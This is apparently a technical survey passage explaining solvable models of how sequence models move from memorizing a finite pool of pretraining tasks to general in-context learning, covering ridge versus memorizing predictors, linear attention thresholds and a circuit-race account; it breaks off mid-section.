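# Solvable models of the transition from memorizing pretraining tasks to general in-context learning

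## The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to solve a task from examples in its prompt (the input it receives when used), with no change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives an example in which a prompt pairs "up" with "down" and "low" with "high", then ends on "small", and a language model continues with "big". The prompt contains no instruction to produce antonyms, so the model gets the rule from the pairs.

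A model can arrive at the antonym "big" in two ways. Training may have stored the antonym rule in the weights, along with thousands of others, so that the examples only identify which rule to use. Or the network may compute the rule from the examples, in which case it should also handle rules that were not in the training data. The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart on familiar rules but behave very differently on new ones. Which one the model learns depends heavily on how many distinct rules the training data contained. A solvable model of this transition is an artificial setup simple enough that one can derive mathematically where the change from one mechanism to the other happens and why.

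Such a derivation is easier for artificial data, where the number of tasks is known exactly, than for real text, where nobody knows how to count them. A *task* is the hidden rule behind one training sequence, such as a vector of regression coefficients, a pairing of items with labels, a Markov chain or a topic, depending on the setup. T is the number of distinct tasks in the training data, which many papers call task diversity and write as M, K or k. L is the number of examples or tokens in a prompt, d is the dimension of an input, and n is the number of training sequences. T can be much smaller than n, since a training set can contain a hundred million sequences but only four tasks.

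### In-context linear regression

Much of the theory studies in-context linear regression. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) proposed the version with a finite pool of tasks. Earlier experiments had drawn a new task for every training sequence, which left no fixed set of tasks to memorize.

The construction runs as follows. Before training starts, draw T vectors $w_1,\dots,w_T$ from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and freeze them. To make one training sequence, pick a vector $w$ from this pool at random, all T being equally likely. Then draw inputs $x_1,\dots,x_L$ from a standard Gaussian and compute a noisy linear target for each:

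$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The model reads $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ in order and, at each input $x_k$, predicts $y_k$ from the pairs before it. Each sequence therefore contains L regression problems with the same hidden $w$, the first with no examples and the last with L − 1. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all L predictions.

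Inputs and noise are fresh in every sequence, so memorization here means recalling the T vectors, not individual sequences. A trained model is tested separately on new sequences from the frozen pool (seen tasks) and on sequences that each use a new $w$ drawn from the Gaussian (new tasks).

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) give each input coordinate variance 1/d, while Raventós and colleagues give it variance 1. The formulas below hold for either variance, but the choice affects any comparison of numbers because, at equal noise, L examples with variance 1/d carry only about as much information as L/d examples with variance 1.

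### Deriving both predictors

Call the pairs before position k, together with $x_k$, the context $S$. For a fixed context, the expected squared error of a prediction $f(S)$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-y_k)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f(S)-\mathbb{E}[y_k\mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y_k \mid S).$$

Only the first part depends on $f$, and it vanishes when $f(S)$ equals the conditional mean of $y_k$. Because the noise has mean zero, that conditional mean is $\hat w^\top x_k$, where $\hat w$ is the average of $w$ over its posterior distribution, meaning the distribution of $w$ after one has taken the examples into account. Bayes' rule supplies it:

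$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\, p(w)\prod_{i<k} p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dw}{\int p(w)\prod_{i<k} p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dw}, \qquad p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The predictor described so far does not specify the prior $p(w)$, the distribution of tasks before any example arrives. There are two natural choices for it.

Suppose the prior is the training pool itself, with probability 1/T on each seen vector. The integrals turn into sums and the result is the memorizing predictor:

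$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i<k}(y_i-w_t^\top x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i<k}(y_i-w_s^\top x_i)^2\big)}\; w_t .$$

Raventós and colleagues call the memorizing predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It is a weighted average of the pretraining tasks. The weights are a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one, and each task's weight falls exponentially with its squared error on the prompt's examples. With no examples, the weights are equal and the estimate is the mean of the pretraining tasks. The squared error is summed over examples, so the differences between tasks grow as the prompt gets longer, and soon nearly all the weight is on one task.

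Now let the prior be the Gaussian that produced the pool. The exponent of prior times likelihood is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $y$ collects their targets. This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is again Gaussian. Completing the square gives its covariance, $\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$, and its mean, which is the generalizing predictor:

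$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

This is ridge regression, ordinary least squares with a penalty $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ that shrinks the estimate towards zero. Its formula contains none of the T vectors in the pool, so a network can implement it without storing them. A network that implements the memorizing predictor has to hold the whole pool in its weights.

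### An example in one dimension

Let $d=1$ and let the pool contain two tasks, $w=+1$ and $w=-1$. The noise variance is 0.25. The true task is $w=0.5$, which is not in the pool. The prompt has four examples, all at $x=1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the sampled noise is zero in each example, so every target is 0.5.

The memorizer weights each $w$ by how well it fits the examples. The squared errors sum to 4 × 0.5² = 1 for $w=+1$ and 4 × 1.5² = 9 for $w=-1$. Dividing by $-2\sigma^2=-0.5$ gives exponents of −2 and −18. The weight on $w=-1$ is therefore smaller by a factor of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, and the prediction at $x=1$ is 1 to six decimal places. Ridge regression has $X^\top X=4$ and $X^\top y=2$, so it predicts 2/(4 + 0.25) = 0.47.

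If the true task had been the seen one, $w=+1$, the memorizer would again have predicted 1.00, correctly, and ridge would have predicted 4/4.25 = 0.94. The same calculation for other prompt lengths gives the following results.

| Noise-free examples at x = 1 | True w | Memorizing predictor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (seen) | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 (seen) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1 (seen) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
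| 1 | 0.5 (new) | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 (new) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.5 (new) | 1.00 | 0.49 |

On a seen task, the memorizer is nearly correct after one example, while ridge needs many, because choosing between two candidates takes less evidence than estimating a number. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, observe the same for Markov chains, where identifying a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one. On a new task, extra examples don't improve the memorizer's prediction and only increase its confidence in a wrong answer.

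Ridge still does worse than the memorizer on the seen tasks when the four examples are noisy. Its squared error in estimating $w$, averaged over the noise, is 1/17, about 0.059, against roughly 0.0001 for the memorizer. On the new task $w=0.5$, the errors are about 0.056 for ridge and 0.27 for the memorizer.

### Why a trained model should memorize, and often does not

Because training sequences come from the pool, the memorizing predictor is by construction the function with the lowest expected training loss at every finite T. Ridge can come close when the pool is large. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that for any fixed context, the memorizer's estimate converges to ridge's as T goes to infinity. They add that at any finite T, a model can still lower its loss by specializing to the tasks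 in the pool, but it then does worse on all others.

There was also good reason to think that transformers find the Bayes-optimal answer for whatever distribution they train on. Panwar and colleagues checked this on regression problems whose task vectors came from a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, centred at +3 and −3 along one axis. The trained network's error almost exactly matched that of the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture. The regression vector implied by the network's outputs was also nearly identical to the Bayesian one at every prompt length. If the same holds for a finite pool of tasks, the network should end up as the memorizer, which is useless on new tasks.

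Networks trained on finite pools of tasks nevertheless often solve new ones. Turnbull and Simon call such generalization "strange indeed, and ... in fact rather paradoxical". A model that generalizes here has not reached the optimum of its training objective. Networks often fall short of optima, but it is harder to explain why training lands close to ridge, which is optimal for new tasks, out of all the functions with slightly more loss than the memorizer.

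### The experiment of Raventós and colleagues

A practical concern motivated the finding that started this line of theory. Developers would like an assistant to follow any instruction, but they train it on a small and unrepresentative sample of all instructions. Raventós and colleagues studied this problem in linear regression because there they could set T directly and compare a trained network with both optimal predictors.

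Their main network was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and two attention heads per layer. The problem had d = 8, up to L = 16 examples and noise variance 0.25. Training ran for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, 128 million sequences in all. They varied the number of tasks T up to $2^{20}$, about a million. Even at T = 16,384, each task appeared in nearly 8,000 different sequences, so a shortage of examples per task is not the obvious reason for a failure to memorize.

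To say which predictor a network resembled, they measured the distance between its outputs and the predictor's:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L\,d}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(S_k)-\hat y_k\big)^2\right],$$

where $f(S_k)$ is the network's k-th prediction and $\hat y_k$ is the prediction of the memorizer or of ridge on the same context. They computed this on seen tasks and on new ones. It is a comparison of behaviour only, and a small distance does not establish that the network carries out ridge regression internally.

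With up to about $2^6 = 64$ tasks, the network's error matched the memorizer's, which was optimal on seen tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, the network began to do much better than the memorizer on new tasks and slightly worse on seen ones. By $2^{15}$ tasks, its error on new tasks was as low as ridge regression's, even for task vectors halfway between two seen ones, where the memorizer does badly.

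The drift is gradual, so a threshold needs a definition. Raventós and colleagues defined it as the T at which the effect of more sequences per task reverses. They increased n at fixed T by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024. For pools of up to $2^{14}$ tasks, this made the network more like the memorizer, at least on seen tasks. Somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) the effect reversed, and for larger pools more data made the network more like ridge, even though predictors with lower training loss existed. The reversal occurred in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size. They inferred that the gradual crossover would sharpen into a true phase transition as n went to infinity, an extrapolation from consistent results across three batch sizes and two run lengths.

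Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks above the threshold were simply undertrained. They used a smaller network, with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Extending its training to two million steps, four times the original length, did not move the threshold. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance to ridge first shrank and then grew again as the network turned into the memorizer. The moment of closest approach came later for larger pools, in proportion to $T^{0.47}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance never turned upward within the two million steps, although this rule predicted that it would. Raventós and colleagues interpreted the break from the rule as a difference in the learning dynamics. They also conceded that the runs were finite and that the learning rate decayed to zero,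 so undertraining is not fully ruled out.

In transience, general in-context learning appears during training and is then replaced by memorization. The model's error on new tasks falls, reaches a minimum and then rises, while its error on seen tasks keeps falling. Panwar and colleagues also reported this pattern in 2023.

Another possibility is that a network above the threshold has simply memorized the pool imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each seen vector in the memorizer's prior with a small Gaussian and tuned the width of the Gaussians for the best performance on new tasks. From $2^{13}$ tasks on, the network still beat this smoothed memorizer. They also compared the weights of networks trained on finite pools with those of networks that got a fresh task for every sequence. For pools of about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, averaging the two sets of weights barely raised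 the training loss, whereas for smaller pools it raised the loss much more. Training on a large finite pool therefore leads to the same region of weight space as training on an infinite one.

Several other changes moved the threshold, and any theory of it has to account for them.

- The threshold rose slowly with the dimension of the problem, to roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks at d = 8, 16 and 32. These runs used a larger network, prompts of 2d examples, and noise scaled to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.
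- Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero during training, lowered it. The networks that generalized under strong weight decay were also worse copies of ridge.
- A wider or deeper version of the small network had a higher threshold. Widening the main network made no visible difference.

With task vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, the threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

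Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters, the same d and L, and half the noise variance. Their fully trained networks behaved like the memorizer up to 128 tasks, like ridge from 362 tasks, and somewhere in between at 182 and 256. These numbers are far below 16,384, partly because Carroll and colleagues judged networks by which predictor they resembled at the end of training. By that sort of criterion, the main network of Raventós and colleagues was already moving away from the memorizer's behavior somewhere above 64 tasks. The rest of the gap presumably comes from architecture and training, which is a reason not to treat any particular number as a property of the regression problem.

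### Three different thresholds

In papers on this subject, a threshold in the number of tasks, T, can refer to any of three numbers, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments. The first is the T at which the memorizing and generalizing predictors become the same function. The second is the critical number of tasks, T\*, at which a network with a given training budget switches from one predictor to the other. The third is capacity, the T beyond which a given network cannot memorize the pool however long it trains.

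The point where the predictors coincide has nothing to do with networks, and a rough estimate is easy. Take a prompt with L examples and L well above d, so that $X^\top X$ is close to $L$ times the identity. The posterior under the Gaussian prior is then a small cloud around the ridge estimate, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$ in each of the d directions. The seen tasks came from a Gaussian of width 1, so the share of them that falls inside the cloud is of order $(\sigma/\sqrt L)^d$, and their expected number is about

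$$T\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right)^{d}.$$

If this number is far below one, at most one seen task lies near the data, and the memorizer uses that task. If it is far above one, averaging over the seen tasks in the cloud is nearly the same as averaging over the whole cloud, so the memorizer makes nearly the same prediction as ridge regression. The two predictors should start to agree when the number reaches one, at $T\approx(\sqrt L/\sigma)^d$.

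In the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues, $d = 8$ and $\sigma/\sqrt L = 0.5/4 = 1/8$, which gives $T\approx 8^8=2^{24}$, about 17 million. They scale $L$ and the noise with dimension, which keeps the ratio at 1/8, so the estimate is $8^{16}$ for $d = 16$ and $8^{32}$ for $d = 32$.

| d | L | Estimated T at which the predictors coincide | Switch that Raventós and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
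| 8 | 16 | $2^{24}$ | about $2^{14}$ |
| 16 | 32 | $2^{48}$ | about $2^{15}$ |
| 32 | 64 | $2^{96}$ | about $2^{16}$ |

The left-hand figures are order-of-magnitude estimates that omit constant factors, some of which would raise them and others lower them. A typical task vector in eight dimensions lies about $\sqrt 8$ from the origin, where the Gaussian is thinner than at its centre, which raises the requirement about fiftyfold. Random inputs do not cover all directions evenly, which lowers it about fourfold at L = 16. The estimate also applies only to full prompts; after two or three examples the cloud is much wider and a modest pool is enough to fill it. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to explain the gap in the table. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about scaling more formally, arguing that the pool and the Gaussian are indistinguishable only if T is exponentially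 large in d. The measured switch point, however, only doubles when d doubles.

At the measured switch in d = 8, the expected number of seen tasks inside the cloud is less than 1/500. A memorizer with a full prompt would pick out the right seen task almost every time but still fail on new ones. This rules out the easiest explanation of the puzzle, that networks generalize because the memorizer also generalizes on a large pool.

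T\* depends on the network and its training, so it has to be measured. It is between 16,384 and 32,768 for one network of Raventós and colleagues, between 2,048 and 4,096 for their smaller one, and a few hundred for that of Carroll and colleagues. The main purpose of the solvable models is to explain its size.

Capacity is harder to measure, because no finite run can show that a network would never memorize. The best evidence so far that it is a separate threshold comes from Gibson and colleagues, who trained two-layer transformers on T Markov chains. Above a first boundary, which they attribute to a race between parts of the network during training, the network learned to generalize. For T not far above that boundary, generalization was transient, and the time before memorization took over grew so steeply with T that it appeared to diverge at a second, higher value. They interpret this second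 value as a limit on what the network can store. Between the two boundaries, the same network trained on the same pool generalizes after a short run and memorizes after a long one. T\* must then rise with the length of training until it reaches capacity.

The regression results only partly fit this picture. The main network of Raventós and colleagues has eight times as many weights as the small one, estimated as depth times width squared, and its threshold is also about eight times higher. Training the small network for longer did not move its threshold. Both results look like signs of a storage limit, but then widening the main network should have raised its threshold, and it did not. Carroll and colleagues found that their networks above the threshold never moved away from ridge. They list limited capacity, too little training, and a loss of the network's ability to keep learning as possible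 reasons, and also consider that gradient training may differ here from the Bayesian theory they use as a guide. Their preliminary analysis did not determine the cause.

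## Linear attention models with an exact threshold in the number of tasks

The transformers in which researchers have measured T\* are too complicated to solve mathematically. Lu and colleagues instead analyzed a single layer of linear attention, for which they could derive the error on seen and new tasks as a function of T, L, n and d. In the limit of long prompts and plentiful training data, this network does worse on new tasks than on seen ones until T reaches exactly d, the input dimension.

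### Attention as a regression on prompt features

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in the prompt. Each position holds a vector called a token. An attention layer multiplies each token by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output at a position is a weighted sum of the values, with weights computed from the inner products of that position's query with every key. Linear attention uses the inner products themselves as weights, whereas an ordinary transformer first normalizes them with a softmax.

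Lu and colleagues put one example in each token, with $x_i$ on top and $y_i$ below it. A final token holds a new input $x$ and a zero in place of the missing target, and the model's prediction is the entry that the layer outputs in that slot. The model therefore predicts once per prompt, after all L examples. They set one block of weights to zero, because the symmetry of the problem suggests that it is useless, and multiplied out the matrices. The prediction becomes

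$$\hat y = x^\top (G\,u + s\,g), \qquad u=\frac{d}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i, \qquad s=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_i^2 .$$

Here $G$ is a $d\times d$ matrix and $g$ a vector of length $d$, and both come from the trained weights. The prompt enters only through $x$, $u$ and $s$.

This formula is linear in $G$ and $g$. Each training sequence provides one target and $d(d+1)$ features, which are the products of the entries of $x$ with those of $u$ and with $s$. Minimizing the squared error with a penalty on the size of the weights is therefore ridge regression with $n$ data points and $d(d+1)$ unknowns, which has a closed-form solution. This regression is done once, during training, whereas the generalizing predictor does a new ridge regression on the $L$ examples in each prompt.

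The layer can solve new tasks because $u$ estimates the task vector $w$. Each input coordinate has variance $1/d$, so the average of $y_i x_i$ over many examples approaches $w/d$, and $u$ approaches $w$. With long prompts, setting $G$ to the identity and $g$ to zero gives the right answer for every task.

The generalizing predictor multiplies the same sum, $\sum y_i x_i$, by $(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$, which it computes from the inputs in the prompt. Linear attention has to use one fixed matrix for all prompts. The two agree when L is much larger than d, since $X^\top X$ is then close to $(L/d)I$. In shorter prompts, the fixed matrix is a worse choice. Each coordinate of $u$ differs from that of $w$ by a random error with variance of about

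$$q=(1+\sigma^2)\frac{d}{L},$$

which is not zero even when the targets are noise-free, because a finite set of random inputs does not cover all directions evenly.

### Why the threshold is at T = d

Lu and colleagues let d go to infinity while holding L/d, T/d and n/d² constant. They chose these ratios because estimating a vector with d entries takes a number of examples proportional to d, estimating the covariance of the task distribution takes a number of tasks proportional to d, and fitting about d² weights takes a number of sequences proportional to d². In this limit, the errors on seen and new tasks depend only on the three ratios, the noise variance and the weight penalty. They derived formulas for these errors with random matrix theory. Some steps are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 match the results.

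The logic is easiest to see with unlimited training sequences. The vector $g$ can then do little except reproduce the average task in the pool, which is close to zero when T is large, so leave it out. What remains is the problem of finding the best linear estimate of $w$ from the noisy measurement $u$. The standard solution is

$$G = S\,(S+qI)^{-1}, \qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t w_t^\top .$$

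The pool of tasks affects the trained network only through $S$, which is essentially the covariance matrix of the seen tasks. Each task adds one direction to $S$. If T is smaller than d, the seen tasks have no component in d − T directions, and $G$ maps any part of a new task that lies in those directions to zero. Once T exceeds d, the seen tasks span the whole space, and for long prompts (small $q$) $G$ approaches the identity.

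To measure generalization, Lu and colleagues subtract the error on seen tasks from the error on new ones. For long prompts and many training sequences, this gap tends to

$$\Big(1-\frac{T}{d}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{Ld}{n}\Big)\ \text{ for } T<d, \qquad 0\ \text{ for } T>d .$$

(Lu and colleagues print the ratio Ld/n upside down in this limit, which conflicts with their general error formula.) The first factor is the share of a new task outside the span of the seen tasks. At T = d/2, the network misses half of the variance in new tasks' targets. The second factor comes from overfitting. In directions that no seen task uses, $u$ contains only random error, so the regression fits the weights there to noise. Those weights do little harm on seen tasks, but on new tasks they multiply a real signal.

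The gap has a sharp corner at T = d only in this limit. When L/d and n/d² are finite, the gap falls smoothly, and for large T it shrinks in proportion to d/T. Ridge has zero gap at every T because it does not depend on the pool, while the gap for the memorizing predictor (dMMSE) closes only at exponentially large T.

A model can have a small gap and still be bad, because its errors on seen and new tasks can be equally large. This happens in linear attention when n is close to d². There are then about as many sequences as weights, the model fits the noisy training targets exactly, and without a weight penalty the error diverges on both kinds of task. The error falls again as n grows further, which is known as double descent. For T = 2d, n = 3d² and very long prompts, the formula gives an error on new tasks of twice the lowest possible error, which is the noise variance.

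Only the covariance of the pool matters, and it depends on the shape of the task distribution as well as on T. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyze how well the covariance of the training tasks matches that of the test tasks. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study tasks confined to a lower-dimensional subspace.

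### Experiments with softmax transformers

Lu and colleagues also trained networks that their theory does not cover. These included softmax attention layers, and transformers with two or three blocks, where each block combines softmax attention with a small feedforward network. They trained on a fixed set of n sequences, typically for 10,000 passes, and varied d between 20 and 80.

Double descent appeared in every architecture. In theory, the peak occurs when the number of sequences is proportional to d². The fitted exponents were 2.13 and 2.08 for the transformers with two and three blocks, 1.87 for linear attention with all its weight matrices, and 1.66 for softmax attention without the feedforward part.

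They tested the transition in T on the two-block transformer, with L = d and n = 10d². The curves for d = 20, 40 and 80 lay close together when plotted against T/d, and the gap between new and seen tasks approached zero somewhat below T = d. So the number of tasks needed grew in proportion to d, as the theory predicts, though this network needed slightly fewer tasks than linear attention does.

The thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured also grow roughly in proportion to d, but at about 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of one. Part of this difference comes from how the two groups defined their thresholds. The amount of data probably matters too. At d = 80 and T = 80, Lu and colleagues trained their transformer on 64,000 sequences, or 800 per task. Raventós and colleagues trained their networks on about ten times as many per task near the threshold, which gave the networks much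 more opportunity to memorize.

### How the weights change during training

The results above concern networks at the end of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves for the whole training trajectory of a nearly identical linear attention model with noise-free targets. Because the loss is quadratic in the weights, gradient descent with very small steps follows a linear differential equation whose solution is a sum of exponentials.

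To write it down, they used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. Let $h_i$ be the Hessian's eigenvalues without the weight penalty, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and $z_i$ the component of the weights along the i-th eigenvector. Then

$$z_i(t)=e^{-(h_i+\lambda)t}\,z_i(0)+\Big(1-e^{-(h_i+\lambda)t}\Big)\frac{b_i}{h_i+\lambda},$$

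where $b_i$ measures how strongly the training targets correlate with the prompt features along that eigenvector. Each component moves from its starting value to its final value independently of the others, and it moves faster where the loss is steeper.

If an eigenvalue is zero, the training data contain no information about that direction, and $b_i$ is also zero. The weight component along that direction stays at its initial value unless a weight penalty shrinks it to zero. There are $d(d+1)$ weights, and each training sequence can remove at most one zero eigenvalue. With d = 10, ten sequences leave at least 100 of the 110 eigenvalues at zero, and 100 sequences leave at least 10.

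Bai and Huang trained the network on 10 tasks and on 100 tasks, with prompts of L = 100 examples, zero initial weights and λ = 0.01. The training loss quickly settled in both cases. With 10 tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training, so the trained network was worse than one that always outputs zero. With 100 tasks, it fell steadily. The closed-form solution reproduced both trajectories. The rise with 10 tasks is ordinary overfitting, not transience, which would require the loss on new tasks to fall first.

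They also ran the model without a weight penalty, with random noise added to the gradient steps and the block of weights corresponding to $g$ fixed at zero, which leaves d² weights. When n is below d², the noise pushes the weights along the flat directions without limit, so the network never settles. The network began to generalize only after n passed d² and the flat directions disappeared.

In this model, every training sequence has its own task, so T always equals n. Bai and Huang attribute the change between their two runs to task diversity, but the number of sequences also grew tenfold. In the terms of Lu and colleagues, T/d went from 1 to 10 and n/d² from 0.1 to 1. The increase in n/d² is probably what mattered. If the network had trained on unlimited sequences from only ten tasks, the formula for $G$, treating d = 10 as large, gives an error on new tasks of about 0.22 of the variance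 of the targets. That would be substantial generalization, which the run with ten sequences did not achieve.

### Nonlinear tasks

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, kept T and n separate and made the tasks nonlinear. In their setup, the target is $f(a^\top x/\sqrt d)$ plus noise, where the function $f$ is the same for all tasks and the direction $a$ is the task. They drew a pool of T such directions and compared two networks:

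- A *kernel learner* passes each input through D fixed nonlinear functions, here polynomials of degree one and two, and then applies linear attention to the D results.
- A *feature learner* applies linear attention to the raw inputs, then passes the single number that comes out through a nonlinear function that it learns in a second stage of training.

They calculated the errors of both with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data, and checked the results by training the networks. The replica method has not been proven correct in general.

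With d = 32, T = 24 and 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner did slightly better than the feature learner on seen tasks, with an error of 0.037 against 0.046, but much worse on new tasks, with 0.657 against 0.354. Gu and colleagues then varied T from 24 to 192 at d = 24. A larger pool of tasks narrowed the gap between seen and new tasks for both networks. The feature learner mainly improved on new tasks, while the kernel learner also got worse on seen tasks and lost its advantage there.

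Their formulas show why. With unlimited training data, no noise and long prompts, the error on seen tasks is approximately

$$\text{kernel: } \frac{T}{L}, \qquad\qquad \text{feature: } \frac53\cdot\frac{\min(T,d)}{L}.$$

As in the linear case, the trained matrix keeps the directions that the seen tasks span and removes the rest. Each direction it keeps also lets through some of the random error in the prompt. For the feature learner, this error stops growing at T = d, when the matrix keeps all d directions. The kernel learner works in D dimensions (323 at d = 24), so each additional task adds a direction, and more error, long after T passes d. The formulas for the two learners cross at T = 5d/3, or 40 tasks at d = 24, and in the experiments the kernel learner's advantage disappeared between 24 and 48 tasks. The factor 5/3 is specific to this example's function $f$, which gets three quarters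 of its variance from a linear term and the rest from a quadratic one.

The result suggests that the threshold in linear attention depends on the dimension of the space in which the attention layer compares tokens, which need not be the input dimension. By the same argument, the kernel learner needs on the order of D tasks before its task pool spans the whole space.

### Linear attention cannot memorize the pool

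Turnbull and Simon object that linear attention models "cannot express the memorizing solution". A network that cannot represent the memorizing predictor cannot switch from it to the generalizing one, so the transition at T = d must be a different one. They add that such models cannot, by construction, show transience.

To illustrate the difference in two dimensions, let the pool contain the tasks (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and assume long prompts and unlimited training sequences. $G$ is then the projection onto the diagonal line through both tasks, and $g$ is zero because the pool is symmetric. The second pool in the table also contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which makes its covariance the identity.

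| Pool | True task | Estimate by linear attention | Estimate by the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±(1, 1) | (1, 1), seen | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| ±(1, 1) | (3, 3), new | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| ±(1, 1) | (3, 1), new | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1) | (3, 1), new | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |

Linear attention gets (3, 3) right with the smaller pool because that task lies on the line spanned by the seen tasks. The memorizing predictor always returns the nearest seen task, which requires weights that depend exponentially on the errors in the prompt, whereas linear attention's estimate $Gu$ is linear in the targets. When T < d, linear attention stores the subspace spanned by the seen tasks and generalizes within it.

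The objection is correct, and it limits how well these models can explain why a transformer generalizes when memorizing would lower its training loss. When T is well above d, the generalizing solution is close to the best that linear attention can achieve, so there is no much better solution for training to find. Experiments by Raventós and colleagues show that real transformers are not restricted in this way. At d = 8, their network matched the memorizing predictor with up to about 64 tasks, eight times the number at which linear attention already covers every direction.

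The models explain how a modest pool of tasks can be enough. A network that uses only the covariance of the pool needs about d tasks, not exponentially many, because d tasks are enough to span the space. This holds whatever the reason the network uses only the covariance. In linear attention the reason is the architecture, but a transformer that could store the whole pool would behave similarly for as long as it had learned the covariance and little else. The models also predict that the number of sequences such a network needs is proportional to d², which Lu and colleagues roughly confirmed with softmax transformers. The models cannot predict how long a network able to memorize would continue to use little more than the covariance, which determines T\* for that network.

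## A race between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit

Linear attention generalizes partly because it cannot store its pool of tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a small transformer that can store the pool and still generalizes when the pool is large. In their account, one part of the network memorizes while another learns to use the prompt, and whichever finishes first leaves the other with almost no error to learn from. They derived a formula for T\* from this account and tested it on the transformer itself.

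### A classification task with the answer in the prompt

The task is classification. A pool of T items is drawn before training, each a random vector with d = 63 entries of variance 1/d and a random label, +1 or −1. Each item-label pair counts as one task. A prompt contains L = 100 pairs drawn from the pool, followed by the item from one of those pairs without its label. The network has to output the label of this last item, the query. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

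A network can solve a training prompt by recalling the query's label from its weights (in-weights learning) or by finding the copy of the query in the prompt and reading off the label next to it (in-context learning). Nguyen and Reddy tested in-context learning on prompts made of new items with new labels. They tested in-weights learning on prompts made of items from the pool, with the query's copy left out.

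Either ability alone can bring the training loss close to zero, because the labels contain no noise and every training prompt includes the answer.

The network has one softmax attention layer followed by a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden width of 512. Each token contains both an item and its label, so one attention layer is enough to match the query to its copy and retrieve the label. The MLP receives the sum of the attention output and the query's token.

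With 100 examples per prompt, T\* was about 10,000. Well below it, the network recalled the labels of seen items but did no better than chance on new ones. Well above it, the network labelled new items correctly but could not recall an item's label unless the prompt contained a copy. During training, accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to nearly 100%. In much longer runs it fell back to chance if weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP.

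### Reducing the transformer to two numbers and an MLP

The transformer is still too complicated to solve, so Nguyen and Reddy replaced it with a simpler model based on two assumptions.

The *independence assumption* is that the attention layer does all the in-context learning, the MLP does all the in-weights learning, and their outputs add. In the actual transformer, the attention output passes through the MLP. In the reduced model, the MLP takes only the query item $x$ as input and produces a number $z_{\text{MLP}}$, the attention layer produces $z_{\text{att}}$, and the probability of the label +1 is $\sigma(z_{\text{MLP}}+z_{\text{att}})$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and its input is called a logit.

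The other assumption is that two numbers describe everything important about the attention layer. The attention strength $\beta$ sets how strongly the query attends to similar items, and the readout weight $w$ sets how strongly the labels found in this way affect the answer:

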